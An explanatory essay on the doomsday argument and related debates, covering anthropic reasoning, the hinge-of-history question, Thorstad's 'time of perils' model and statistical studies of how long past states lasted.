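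The high success rate is a good answer to the claim that the Cro-Magnon refutes the method, but it is little help to the Cro-Magnon himself. He wants to know how often people at his rank are right, and that depends on how common long futures are, which is what he was trying to find out. Gott makes an exception for people with direct evidence that they are early. For example, a wedding guest should not use his rule to predict the length of the marriage, because she is there to see it begin. The Cro-Magnon could have been early, but he had no direct evidence that he was.

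### Counting existence as evidence

To avoid the argument's conclusion, one must reject a premise. Carter and Leslie assume that, before considering her rank, a person should hold the odds that the ordinary evidence supports, 1:99 in the example above. The self-indication assumption contradicts this by counting one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Her existence therefore favours a total of 200 trillion people over 200 billion by a factor of a thousand, which cancels the equal shift towards the smaller total that comes from her rank.

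| Evidence taken into account | Odds of 200 billion against 200 trillion |
|---|---|
| Wars, diseases, asteroids | 1:99 |
| Also that I exist (divide by 1,000) | 1:99,000 |
| Also my birth rank (multiply by 1,000) | 1:99 |

The Roman would also have kept her initial 1 per cent probability for a total of 60 billion. People at any date would learn from their rank only that the total is at least that large, so the assumption removes both the doomsday argument and the objection from earlier people.

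Bostrom rejects the assumption because it strongly favours theories with more observers when people don't know their rank. In his example, physicists in 2100 have two theories left. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion, and the physical evidence favours neither. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the theories. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory implies a trillion times more observers and is therefore already a trillion times more likely. Their birth ranks can't cancel this out, because nobody knows their rank among all observers in the universe. If one theory implied infinitely many observers, the philosopher would be certain of it.

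*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* calls this example the most effective defence of Carter's methods that its author knows. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) discusses a related difficulty. The self-indication assumption should lead us to expect a universe crowded with civilisations, but astronomers have found no sign of any. The paper presents this as an apparent contradiction, even though astronomers have searched very little so far.

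*Apocalypse Now? Reviving the Doomsday Argument* (2016) objects that the assumption would lead everyone who adopts it to think they live unusually early in human history. In our example, someone who accepts the cancellation is 99 per cent sure she is among the first 0.06 per cent of humans. But this belief comes from her prior of 99 per cent for the larger total. A pessimist whose prior for the smaller total was 99 per cent would still give it 99 per cent, and would think her own position quite ordinary.

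Brewer and colleagues avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem but keep the doomsday shift by counting your birth rank among your memories. Only one human can have a rank of 117 billion, so the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists is the same whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. The total then affects only your chance of being that person rather than any other human, which is 1/N for a total of N people, as in the Carter-Leslie argument. Brewer and colleagues describe the shift as mild. This is fair for someone with strong evidence about the total, but the shift still multiplies the odds of 200 billion against 200 trillion by a thousand.

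### Choosing whom to count

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that future people belong in one's reference class. If the class contains only people born up to now, it has 117 billion members whether humanity ends tomorrow or lasts for a million years. A person's rank is then equally probable either way, and the odds stay at 1:99. Bostrom resists the argument by using the freedom to choose a reference class.

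It is hard to justify stopping there. Bostrom points out that a person may not know when she lives, or may be wrong about it. If she can't tell which of several observers at different times she is, she can hardly leave any of them out of the reference class, since she might later discover that she was one of them. Brewer and colleagues hold that the class must be at least as large as the group one is asking about. Someone who wants to know how many humans there will be, but counts only those already born, has removed the comparison that could inform her.

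We could also use a wider class, such as the whole genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*. Our birth rank in the genus is higher, so the prediction for the genus is more optimistic. Leslie sees no problem in this. If you want to know how many red balls there are in an urn, you decide what counts as red and then calculate. If you define red differently, you are answering a different question. He would let us count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human, or leave them out.

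But the wider the class, the less its end has to do with doom as we understand it, and very narrow classes have the same problem. One commenter on the LessWrong post would count only people who think about this kind of reasoning, who began to appear around 1970. That gives an even chance that the class ends by 2082. It also excludes the Roman and the Cro-Magnon, who never heard of the argument, so they don't count as people it would have misled. The post's author replies that the class is artificial and that people might simply lose interest, which would end the class without harming anybody.

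### Denying the random draw

Sober rejects the premise that we may treat our position as a random draw. He accepts urn analogies when they represent a real chance process. For example, if someone hits you with an arrow on a small island, it makes sense to ask whether the archer was aiming at you or shooting at random. But no process assigns birth dates at random, so he sees no reason to choose probabilities as if one did.

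Sober also argues that the assumption has consequences we can check. Gott's rule implies that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will tend to last. But the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that, within a taxonomic group, a genus or family's chance of extinction does not depend on its age. Under Gott's rule, the Soviet Union, about 50 years old in 1969, also had a one in forty chance of lasting more than another 1,950 years. Sober doubts that anywhere near one in forty repressive regimes lasts that long.

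To test Leslie's version of the argument, Sober suggests looking at the organisations a person has joined. If joining dates were like random draws, then among organisations of the same age that still exist, those she joined earliest should tend to close first. He sees no such tendency. He acknowledges that this test is indirect, because nobody can belong to several species in turn.

One set of figures in Sober's own article supports Gott. When Gott published his paper in 1993, there were 44 plays and musicals on Broadway, and 38 of them had closed by the start of 2002. If 1993 was a random moment in each run, it should have fallen in the first half about as often as in the second. It fell in the first half for 20 shows and in the second for 18. Random sampling seems to describe Broadway shows quite well, but biological families badly. Sober concludes that we need evidence to tell whether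 it holds in a given case. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, goes further and denies that the argument has any predictive power.

In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* (2001), Bostrom answers the objection about the missing mechanism by saying that the self-sampling assumption concerns rational credence, not objective chance. Someone can reasonably give each of three closed doors a one in three probability of hiding a prize without believing that anybody chose the door at random. But the assumption then needs some other support, and the urn example gives it less than it seems to. Mr Simpson could have held the ball for a minute before looking at its number, and what he should have believed during that minute determines what he should believe after looking. To support the doomsday argument in the same way, we would need to describe a person who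 has all her present evidence about the dangers to humanity but no idea of her birth rank. Bostrom tries to construct such a case with alien civilisations, finds that it fails, and calls this a loose end that sceptics may hold on to.

*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) asks what people should believe once they know their place in the order of human births. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will die out after 100 billion people and a 50 per cent chance that it will last until there have been 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. On the Carter-Leslie reasoning, the odds should now be a million to one in favour of early extinction. If the outcome depended on a fair coin that nobody had yet tossed, you would have to be almost certain which way it would land.

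Thomas thinks your credence should be 50 per cent. In ordinary life, people match their credence to a known chance while knowing who they are and when they live, so he applies the rule to people who have that knowledge. It follows that before learning your rank, you should have favoured late doom by a million to one. Thomas doesn't think we should trust our intuition that this is absurd, because a person in that state would know almost nothing about who or when she was.

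He supports this with the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty. She goes to sleep on Sunday, and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and Tuesday, with no memory of Monday when she wakes the second time. Once she learns that it is Monday, Thomas's rule gives heads a probability of one half. Working backwards, she should have given heads one third before learning the day, because tails leads to two wakings and heads to only one. Not knowing the day makes the outcome with more wakings more probable, and learning that it is Monday restores the original chance. Not knowing one's birth rank works in the same way.

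Thomas reaches the same result as the self-indication assumption without treating existence as evidence. He thinks the case for treating it as evidence is shaky, since a person may know that she exists without needing any evidence. On his account, a Roman who knew that humanity had a 1 per cent chance of ending at 60 billion people would have continued to believe that.

His principle matches credence to chance only given some hypothesis about the chances. We don't know which of many possible hazard rates for doom is the true one, and the principle doesn't determine how to divide our credence among them. He adds that anyone who knows that early doom, if it comes, lies in the future already knows her birth rank is no later than that doom would allow. So looking up her rank should change her estimate of the danger very little, if at all.

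## Whether our own time is likely to be special

The doomsday argument starts from the idea that our place in history is ordinary, and concludes that humanity will probably not last very long. Other writers use the same idea to argue against doom. They say that if civilisation ended in our lifetimes, we would be living at a very special time, and any given time is unlikely to be special.

People who call a time special may mean any of three things:

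- It is the last period, because civilisation ends in it.
- It is the most eventful period, because more changes in it than in any other.
- It is the period in which effort does most good, because someone who wants to improve the long-run future can achieve more then than at any other time.

An asteroid that nobody could deflect would make ours the last period, but no effort would help. The centuries in which people took up farming were very eventful but were not the last. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's whole future but had no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because people are influential in his sense only if they know enough to use their chance.

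Someone who predicts that civilisation will end this century needs only the claim that ours is the last period. If she also wants us to drop other good causes and work on preventing the disaster, she needs some version of the claim about effort too.

### A hundred years out of 300,000

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, argues against people who expect AI or anything else to transform civilisation within their lifetimes. He borrows the name from cosmology, where the Copernican principle holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged position. His argument has four steps:

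1. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and may last another 50,000, which makes 300,000 years in all.
2. A long life lasts about 100 years, or 0.033 per cent of that span.
3. The most important period is no more likely to fall in our 100 years than in any other 100.
4. So it probably doesn't overlap with our lives, and anyone who says it does needs extraordinary evidence.

deBoer wrote 0.33 per cent, which is a slip. The correct figure is about 1 in 3,000, so the mistake made his case look ten times weaker than it is on his own premises. He adds that people naturally overrate the importance of their own time, which is a further reason for doubt.

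He calls the 50,000 future years a conservative assumption, because a longer history would make our share of it smaller. That is fair if the question is which period is the most eventful. But someone who predicts the end of civilisation this century denies that there will be another 50,000 years, so the first premise assumes that she is wrong. Even if we grant that humanity will end at a random point in the 300,000 years, we already know that it did not end in the first 250,000, so the chance that it ends in the next 100 years is 100 out of 50,000, or 0.2 per cent. That is six times his corrected figure.

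### What we spread the events over

Scott Alexander's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* mainly disputes the third premise, which it first tests against the past. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in the Petrov incident of 1983, during deBoer's lifetime. What Alexander calls the biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years also happened in that lifetime, although he concedes that a larger but much slower change took place about 130,000 years ago. This would be a remarkable coincidence if every century were equally likely to contain such events. Nobody thinks that new weapons were as likely to appear in a century of the Old Stone Age as in the twentieth century.

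Alexander says the prior depends on what we spread the events over. Large asteroids strike at random times, so we should spread the strikes over calendar time, and deBoer's 0.03 per cent is right for them. The greatest playwright in history could be anyone who ever lived, so we should spread that event over people, and about 7 per cent of all the people ever born are alive now. Inventions depend on technological and economic change, so we should spread them over that change, a large share of which is recent.

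Alexander tries several ways of measuring how much of human progress took place in deBoer's lifetime. World output rose from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion in that time, so the share is two thirds if growth is measured in absolute terms. But a new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 matters less than the invention of farming, which might have raised it from 10 to 100. He therefore prefers proportional growth, which puts the share at about 20 per cent. deBoer had objected that progress slowed after about 1970, and measures of productivity do show a slowdown. They still put about 15 per cent of proportional growth in deBoer's lifetime, and Alexander settles on that figure. There have been two changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles the figure to get about a 30 per cent chance of a change of that size in deBoer's lifetime.

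These shares depend on when we start counting. If a threefold rise in output is a fifth of all proportional growth, output has grown by a factor of 3^5, or 243, since the start. If we started from an economy a hundred times smaller, the share would be 11 per cent instead of 20. But no reasonable starting point brings it near 0.033 per cent.

One doom claim is that a catastrophe will end civilisation within the lifetime of somebody born today. The table shows the prior for this claim under each way of spreading events. We then suppose that we find evidence 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For the last row, we assume, for illustration, that one in ten revolutions on the scale of farming or industry would end civilisation.

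| What the catastrophe depends on | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time (an asteroid) | 0.033% | 0.7% |
| Number of people (a plague that starts in one person) | 7% | 60% |
| Technological change (a new weapon) | 15% | 78% |
| A revolution like farming or industry, fatal one time in ten | 3% | 38% |

Given the same evidence, the claim is very unlikely in the first row and probable in the second and third. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about doom because they spread the probability of the event over different things.

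The higher priors are shares of history so far, which may differ from the chance that something will happen in our lifetimes. Alexander points out that if the apocalypse came tomorrow, 7 per cent of all humans would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes, so we can't dismiss the idea as absurd. But history may go on, and then the share would be smaller. If as many people are still to be born as have been born so far, those alive now are 3.5 per cent of the total. If nine times as many are still to be born, they are 0.7 per cent. Alexander says he doesn't know how to calculate the overall chance, and offers 7 per cent only as a guess. The 15 per cent also describes past progress, so using it for the next lifetime assumes that progress will continue at a similar pace.

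Strong evidence can overwhelm any of these priors. In Alexander's example, the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05 per cent, but someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be almost certain they were born there. A reader of deBoer's essay compares him to a plane passenger who takes comfort in the low rate of crashes after a wing has come off. This reader likens the invention of nuclear weapons to the loss of the wing.

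deBoer could accept both examples, since he allows that extraordinary evidence would change his mind. The Hollywood sign settles where you are, though, while nuclear weapons show only that our time is more dangerous than the Stone Age. To get from there to a high probability of doom this century, we would still need to know how likely people are to use them and whether civilisation would recover.

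### The odds against the hinge of history

Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history". He thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous, and that our descendants could spread through the galaxy if we survived them. MacAskill defines a time's influence as proportional to the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. On this definition, the hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

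He defines it this way because he wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At a return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if opportunities are much better now than they will be later.

The hinge claim would be true if either of two views were correct. The first is that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall once people learn to manage their technology. The second is that somebody will soon invent a technology, most likely superintelligent AI, that lets whoever controls it set civilisation's values permanently.

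MacAskill first argues that the claim has a tiny prior. If we treat ourselves as random members of the human population and a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He notes that a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments for either view are mostly informal ones about the future, and he doubts that they provide much stronger evidence than a good trial.

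He also finds the claim "fishy". Any order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet we believe our eyes when we see one. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if we conclude that we live at the most influential time ever, a mistake in our reasoning is a more likely explanation. People have made this mistake before. The Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

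An earlier version, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), comes close to running the earlier-date test. Suppose people living at the most influential time would certainly see signs of it, and people in one other century in a hundred would see equally convincing signs. Seeing such signs then raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thinks one century in a hundred is too few, because the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars could all have seemed decisive. If the figure is ten in a hundred, the signs raise the prior to only about 1 in 10,000. After allowing for other considerations, he put his own credence between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and said the figures felt made up.

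The factor depends on how we describe the signs. People in many centuries have felt that their own was decisive, but only one of the roughly 2,000 centuries of human history was the first with weapons that might end civilisation. If we count that as the evidence, the factor is about 2,000 and the result is 2 per cent. But people in almost any century could find some description that fits only their own, so the description must be relevant to the fate of civilisation as well as rare.

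MacAskill accepts that two features make the present unusual. Humanity lives on a single planet, where one disaster or one group can affect everybody. The economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last. After 10,000 years of growth at 2 per cent a year, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10^19 times today's world output. If decisive technologies are most likely to appear during fast growth, the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. But this gives little reason to pick our century over the next ten or twenty.

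### Whether the prior should be so low

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was wrong. He argued that extinction can happen only once, so its probability should decline over the centuries instead of spreading evenly across a vast future. Applying Laplace's rule to 2,000 centuries without a decisive event gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for the next century. Ord preferred to count people instead of centuries, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20, because he estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. He also thought that MacAskill's method reached too strong a conclusion, because it would show by reasoning alone that humanity has almost no chance of going extinct in the next century.

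MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for claims such as "I am the strongest person ever". The first human would have to think she had a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest, even if she knew that billions would follow her. If there were only ever three people, their probabilities would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4 instead of 1, even though one of them must be the strongest. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where the total population is very uncertain, or where one occurrence prevents any later one. Extinction meets both conditions and physical strength meets neither, so Ord's prior is the more suitable of the two for a doom argument.

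Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a related fault in the definition. MacAskill's hinge claim includes the prediction that an astronomical number of people will live after us. If we knew this was true, we would know that humanity was not about to go extinct, so reducing the risk of extinction this century would not be urgent. But Parfit used "hinge of history" to mean a time when humanity's survival is in doubt.

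The obvious repair is to require only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of early extinction. Mogensen shows that the prior is then no longer tiny. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we know N, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1/N. If we don't, it is the average of 1/N over the possible futures, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of N.

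In his example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, so that N is 7,700. Let the other 90 per cent go to a future with a trillion trillion people, so that N is 10^18. Then

1 / (average of N) = 1 / (0.1 × 7,700 + 0.9 × 10^18) ≈ 1 in 900,000 trillion

average of 1/N = 0.1 × (1/7,700) + 0.9 × (1/10^18) ≈ 1 in 77,000

The correct figure is more than ten trillion times the other. It is still small, but only because a million people are a small part of one generation. The chance that our generation as a whole is the most influential of those now living or still to come is at least 10 per cent, because there is a 10 per cent chance that it is the last, in which case it is the only one.

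MacAskill might try to keep the prior low by counting past people too. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that anyone deciding whether to spend or save needs to compare us with future people, since nobody can send money to the past. Besides, MacAskill himself believes that we are more influential than anyone before us, so he can hardly use a low prior to argue against that.

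Part of the original argument survives. Many people believe that the danger is high now, that we can reduce it, and that a vast future will follow if we succeed. Together, these beliefs imply a substantial probability that we are among the most influential people ever, so MacAskill's prior counts against the combination. It doesn't count against someone who simply expects humanity to die out soon, because she doesn't expect a vast future.

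### A philanthropist in 1600

MacAskill's second argument is inductive. People's influence has increased over time, mainly because they know more and have better opportunities, and both will probably keep improving. So future people will probably be more influential than we are, and we should leave resources to them.

To support the first step, he asks us to imagine an educated European in 1600 who has money to give away. This donor shares our aim of doing as much good as possible, including for the very long run, but otherwise believes what educated people believed then. The donor thinks that witches can summon storms and that mice grow out of piles of straw. He regards slavery as natural and sees nothing wrong with torturing heretics. He has no idea how long humanity might last, and even if he knew about asteroids and supervolcanoes, he could do nothing about them. We would surely want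 him to pass the money on to us.

The case is less clear for 1920 or 1970, when people could already have known about some risks from new technology. But scientists didn't work out the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and philosophers didn't begin to study the ethics of population size seriously until after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill expects our descendants to see similar gaps in what we know.

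Mogensen has several objections. The argument implies that we are the most influential people so far, which is a special position and should have a low prior by MacAskill's own rule. MacAskill also compares earlier people mainly with us and gives little evidence that their influence grew from one era to the next. Finally, earlier people can affect everyone who comes after them, including us, so it is strange to claim that they had less influence. That claim makes sense only because MacAskill leaves out whatever they could achieve by investing.

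It is also unclear whose beliefs we should use to judge the person in 1600. MacAskill says that the probabilities in his definition are our own. But judged by our beliefs, there may have been excellent things to do in 1600, and the man's ignorance would only have stopped him from finding them. His moral errors would have made him less likely to choose to do good, but would not have reduced the good he could do. Mogensen, crediting a referee and Ben Eggleston, suggests that we imagine the man trying to do the most good, let him choose by his own beliefs, and then judge the result by ours. This fits MacAskill's examples well. It also means that the test measures how wisely people would have acted rather than how much was at stake in their time.

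Mogensen thinks the deeper problem is how to distinguish spending from investing. MacAskill counts time spent winning people over to altruism as investment, yet he treats shaping people's values in 1600, for instance through religion, as a possible case of direct influence. If we defined investment as anything whose benefits come in the distant future, nearly everything people do for the long-run future would count as investment, and the question of whether to invest would have a trivial answer.

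Even a clear trend may be the wrong one to look at. Suppose that a pound did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 10 today, whether it is spent directly or invested. Direct spending has become ten times as effective, but this gives no reason to save, because saving has improved just as much. We would need to know how the gap between the two has changed, and Mogensen finds no such comparison in MacAskill's paper.

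The induction matters less for doom arguments than the prior does, because it concerns who can do the most good and could be sound even if a catastrophe were close. MacAskill separately accounts for the risk that nobody will be there to receive the money, by discounting the future. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 69 per cent chance of surviving the next 200 years, which makes little difference to a 17,000-fold return. But in the other 31 per cent of cases, the catastrophe happens before anyone can use the savings to prevent it.

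### A danger that would have to pass

Humanity's 200,000 years of survival show that extinction risk cannot always have been high. Anyone who thinks it is high today must believe that it rose recently, and nuclear weapons make that easy to believe. Predicting doom requires no further assumption, but anyone who also says that a future of millions of years is at stake must believe that the risk will fall again.

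Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, explains why with a simple model in which the hazard rate is r in every century. Adding up the chances of surviving one century, two centuries and so on gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

If existential risk stays at one in six per century, which is Ord's estimate for this century, we should expect only about five more centuries. If it stays at 1 per cent, we should expect about 99, and at 0.1 per cent, about 999.

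This also limits the good anyone can do. If the risk is 20 per cent and we cut it by a tenth for this century only, we add a tenth of a century to the expected future. If the risk is 2 per cent, cutting it by a tenth adds the same amount. *High risk, low reward*, the version of Thorstad's paper that a philosophy journal published in 2023, concludes that pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for spending on it.

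The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad traces this idea to Sagan, who called the dangerous period the "time of perils". The next table gives the expected number of further centuries, calculated with Thorstad's formula, if a risk of one in six lasts for a while and then drops permanently.

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk then falls to 1% | To 0.1% | To 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
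| 2 centuries | 70 | 695 | 6,945 |
| 10 centuries | 20 | 166 | 1,619 |
| 50 centuries | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The expected future is long only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. A risk of 0.01 per cent is about 1,700 times lower than one in six, and roughly equal to Ord's estimate for all natural risks together. To reach that level, people would have to remove nearly all the danger they have created and prevent it from returning.

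Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. Pessimists think it is high because of new technologies, and future technologies will probably be even more powerful. He considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall anyway.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains that they give few details, and tries to supply some. If nations united, governments would consider a catastrophe's harm to everyone, not just their own citizens. But for a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, this would multiply the number of people its government considers by only twenty. Governments could also become more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

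The argument he finds strongest comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, this eventually drives the risk towards zero. Something similar may happen with pollution, which tends to rise as a poor country develops and fall once it is rich. However, in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. The main result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

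Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up very little of the estimated risk. Thorstad thinks an engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars too. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some settlers would deliberately cut themselves off, partly to escape such dangers, and that only a few settlements would need to survive. Commenters answered that settlements would be fragile and could depend on supplies from Earth, and that distance gives little protection, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in ten years.

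Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that a superintelligent AI in control of civilisation might suppress every other danger. This is a large omission, because many of the pessimists he is answering expect AI to determine whether civilisation survives. He has also granted in an online discussion that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong and lasting fall in risk can make the expected future enormous. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for a billion years adds ten centuries to the expected future, twice what a constant risk of one in six per century allows. But most of the futures in this average are short, so someone who accepts it can still think that humanity will probably be gone within a few centuries.

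Timing is a problem for all of these hopes, especially for settlements far enough away to be safe from a disaster on Earth. If they take a thousand years to build and the risk stays at one in six per century until then, there is only a 16 per cent chance that anyone will be left to finish them.

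## Fallen civilisations as analogies for our own

Anyone who thinks that nothing is special about our time can ask what happened to societies in other times. The Western Roman Empire fell, as did the Maya cities and a long line of Chinese dynasties, and many writers have concluded that our civilisation will fall too. The argument from collapse runs like this:

1. Past civilisations fell.
2. Our civilisation resembles them in the respects that made them fall.
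3. So ours will probably fall as well.

The first premise is close to true by definition, because people call a civilisation "past" only once it has ended. The number of falls also depends on how we divide up history. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BC and AD 1912. Those 2,100 years contain 22 falls if each dynasty counts as a civilisation, but perhaps none if China counts as a single civilisation throughout.

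Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. An analogy is good evidence only if the same cause is at work in both cases. Rome had a senate and so does the United States, but this is relevant only if having a senate helped to bring Rome down. The differences between the cases must also not prevent the cause from having the same effect. A drought can starve a city that grows all its own food, but a city with a railway and money can buy grain from somewhere else.

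Finally, we should choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. Suppose a historian finds that 90 of 100 fallen states were very unequal. We can't tell from this whether inequality is a sign of coming collapse until we look at states that did not fall. If 90 of 100 survivors were just as unequal, the likelihood ratio is 1. If only 45 were, the ratio is 2, and someone who gave a state a 20 per cent chance of falling within a century should raise that to 33 per cent after learning it was very unequal. A book about famous ruins leaves out the survivors, so its readers can't make this comparison.

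### Collapse, extinction and the end of a dynasty

Researchers usually say a society has collapsed when its state disappears and several of the systems that support it also fail. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes a full-scale collapse as the loss of government, written records and shared institutions, along with a fall in population. Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), reviewed in Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), similarly defines collapse as the breakup of systems of power, with "losses in hierarchy, population density, and energy capture". Energy capture is the energy that people obtain from food, fuel and animals.

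No collapse in the historical record came close to causing human extinction. In the mildest cases, a ruling family can lose power while most of its subjects notice little change. Kemp argues that collapse was usually good for ordinary people. Insights' *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare* reports his example of Cahokia, a North American city of about a thousand years ago, and his point that most of the people who wrote laments over fallen states were elites who had lost their privileges. Kirkus Reviews' *Goliath's Curse* adds a modern case, Somalia, which Kemp thinks was better off without its dictatorship.

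Kemp is right to distrust the laments, but people who starved during a collapse left no accounts either. According to Peace Magazine, he recognises that 99.99 per cent of the people of these millennia are missing from the historical record, and critics have accused him of exaggerating the benefits of collapse. Even where he is right about the past, his point may not apply today. Most subjects of ancient states were farmers who could keep feeding themselves when the government disappeared. More than half of the world's people now live in towns and cities and depend on others for food, water and power.

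### How long states last

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known quantitative study of how states end. It applied survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates how the risk of death changes with age, to 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk of ending did not change with age, so an empire in its 200th year was no more likely to end than one in its tenth. Scheffer and colleagues found instead that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They found the same pattern in a second database, Seshat, which covers 291 political units.

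Some news reports presented this as a lifespan. One was Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), although according to its text, 200 years is the age at which the risk stops rising. The risk might level off because individual states stop growing weaker at that age, or because the weakest have all gone by then, leaving a tougher group whose average risk no longer rises.

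For an average lifespan we can use Kemp's book, which gives 326 years for states in general and 155 for the largest empires. If we ignore the lower risk of young states and treat the hazard rate as constant, an average of 326 years means a yearly risk of 1 in 326, and

chance of ending within 100 years = 1 − e^(−100/326) ≈ 26 per cent

For the largest empires, the same calculation gives 48 per cent. These figures are less alarming than they may seem, because not all the endings were collapses. The study drew on MOROS, a database Kemp compiled of the dates between which historians generally agree that each state existed. It counts a state as having ended if all its institutions failed, but also if its political form changed, as when Rome went from republic to empire, or if a coup put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne.

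CSER, the Cambridge existential-risk centre where Kemp did this work, warns users that not all the endings were "collapses or disastrous events". In a stricter version of the database, a state has ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years, but that still includes conquests that left towns and farms intact. If, for illustration, one ending in ten was a full collapse, the chance of a full collapse within a century would be 3 per cent instead of 26.

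The database also omits many of the collapses people usually have in mind. Kemp left out 30 cases because their dates were too uncertain or they may not have been states. They include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island).

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. In the model, a growing population eventually produces more people who expect elite positions than there are positions, and the state breaks down. About 30 per cent of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. Nobody can annex a global society, so most of the endings in the model have no counterpart for the world as a whole. But the largest simulated empires, which had few rivals strong enough to invade them, all broke down from within. If the model is right, a global society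 could still break down this way without outside enemies. However, the model assumes a constant birth rate, and birth rates have fallen across most of the world.

Scheffer and colleagues left out states after 1800, partly because many of them still exist and partly because the researchers think modern states behave in a fundamentally different way. Scheffer told Resource that technology and economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect, so past results are no guarantee for the future. In the Santa Fe Institute press release *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), he says that the mechanisms that destabilised past societies are still relevant. These views are consistent, since a cause can still be present while something new holds it in check. But we can't use the survival curve to judge how well the new protections work, because it includes no states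 that had them.

Peace Magazine reports Kemp's count that 50 of the 202 states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, 35 of them violently. The world's population grew about eightfold over the same two centuries, so states can disappear in large numbers while the civilisation they belong to expands.

### Inequality as the common cause

An argument from the lifespans of past civilisations to our own doom needs a cause of collapse, and Kemp proposes inequality. He calls any hierarchy in which a few people dominate the rest a "Goliath", and argues that success makes Goliaths fragile. According to the Irish Times' *Goliath's Curse* (2025), prosperity leads to competition for status, and elites fight over resources and capture the state. Then, when drought, disease or invasion comes, disillusioned citizens don't work together. This would explain why some states survive a drought that destroys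 others.

Kemp calls inequality the "constant variable" behind these falls. But a condition that nearly all large states share throughout their lives cannot explain why one fell in a given century and its neighbour did not. He would need to show that states about to fall were more unequal than others of the same age, which the survival analysis doesn't do. When Kemp described MOROS in 2024, it did not yet record why each state ended, and Scheffer told Resource that the statistics show nothing about the reasons.

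The best evidence for a gradual weakening comes from much smaller societies. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used eight centuries of yearly data on building and climate from what is now the south-western United States. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances before a sudden change. The researchers looked for this loss of resilience and found it before four of five major transformations. They measured a warning sign year by year, instead of starting from a collapse and searching backwards for what had gone wrong. But all five cases come from one region of maize farmers, and they were changes in belief, art and architecture as well as crises.

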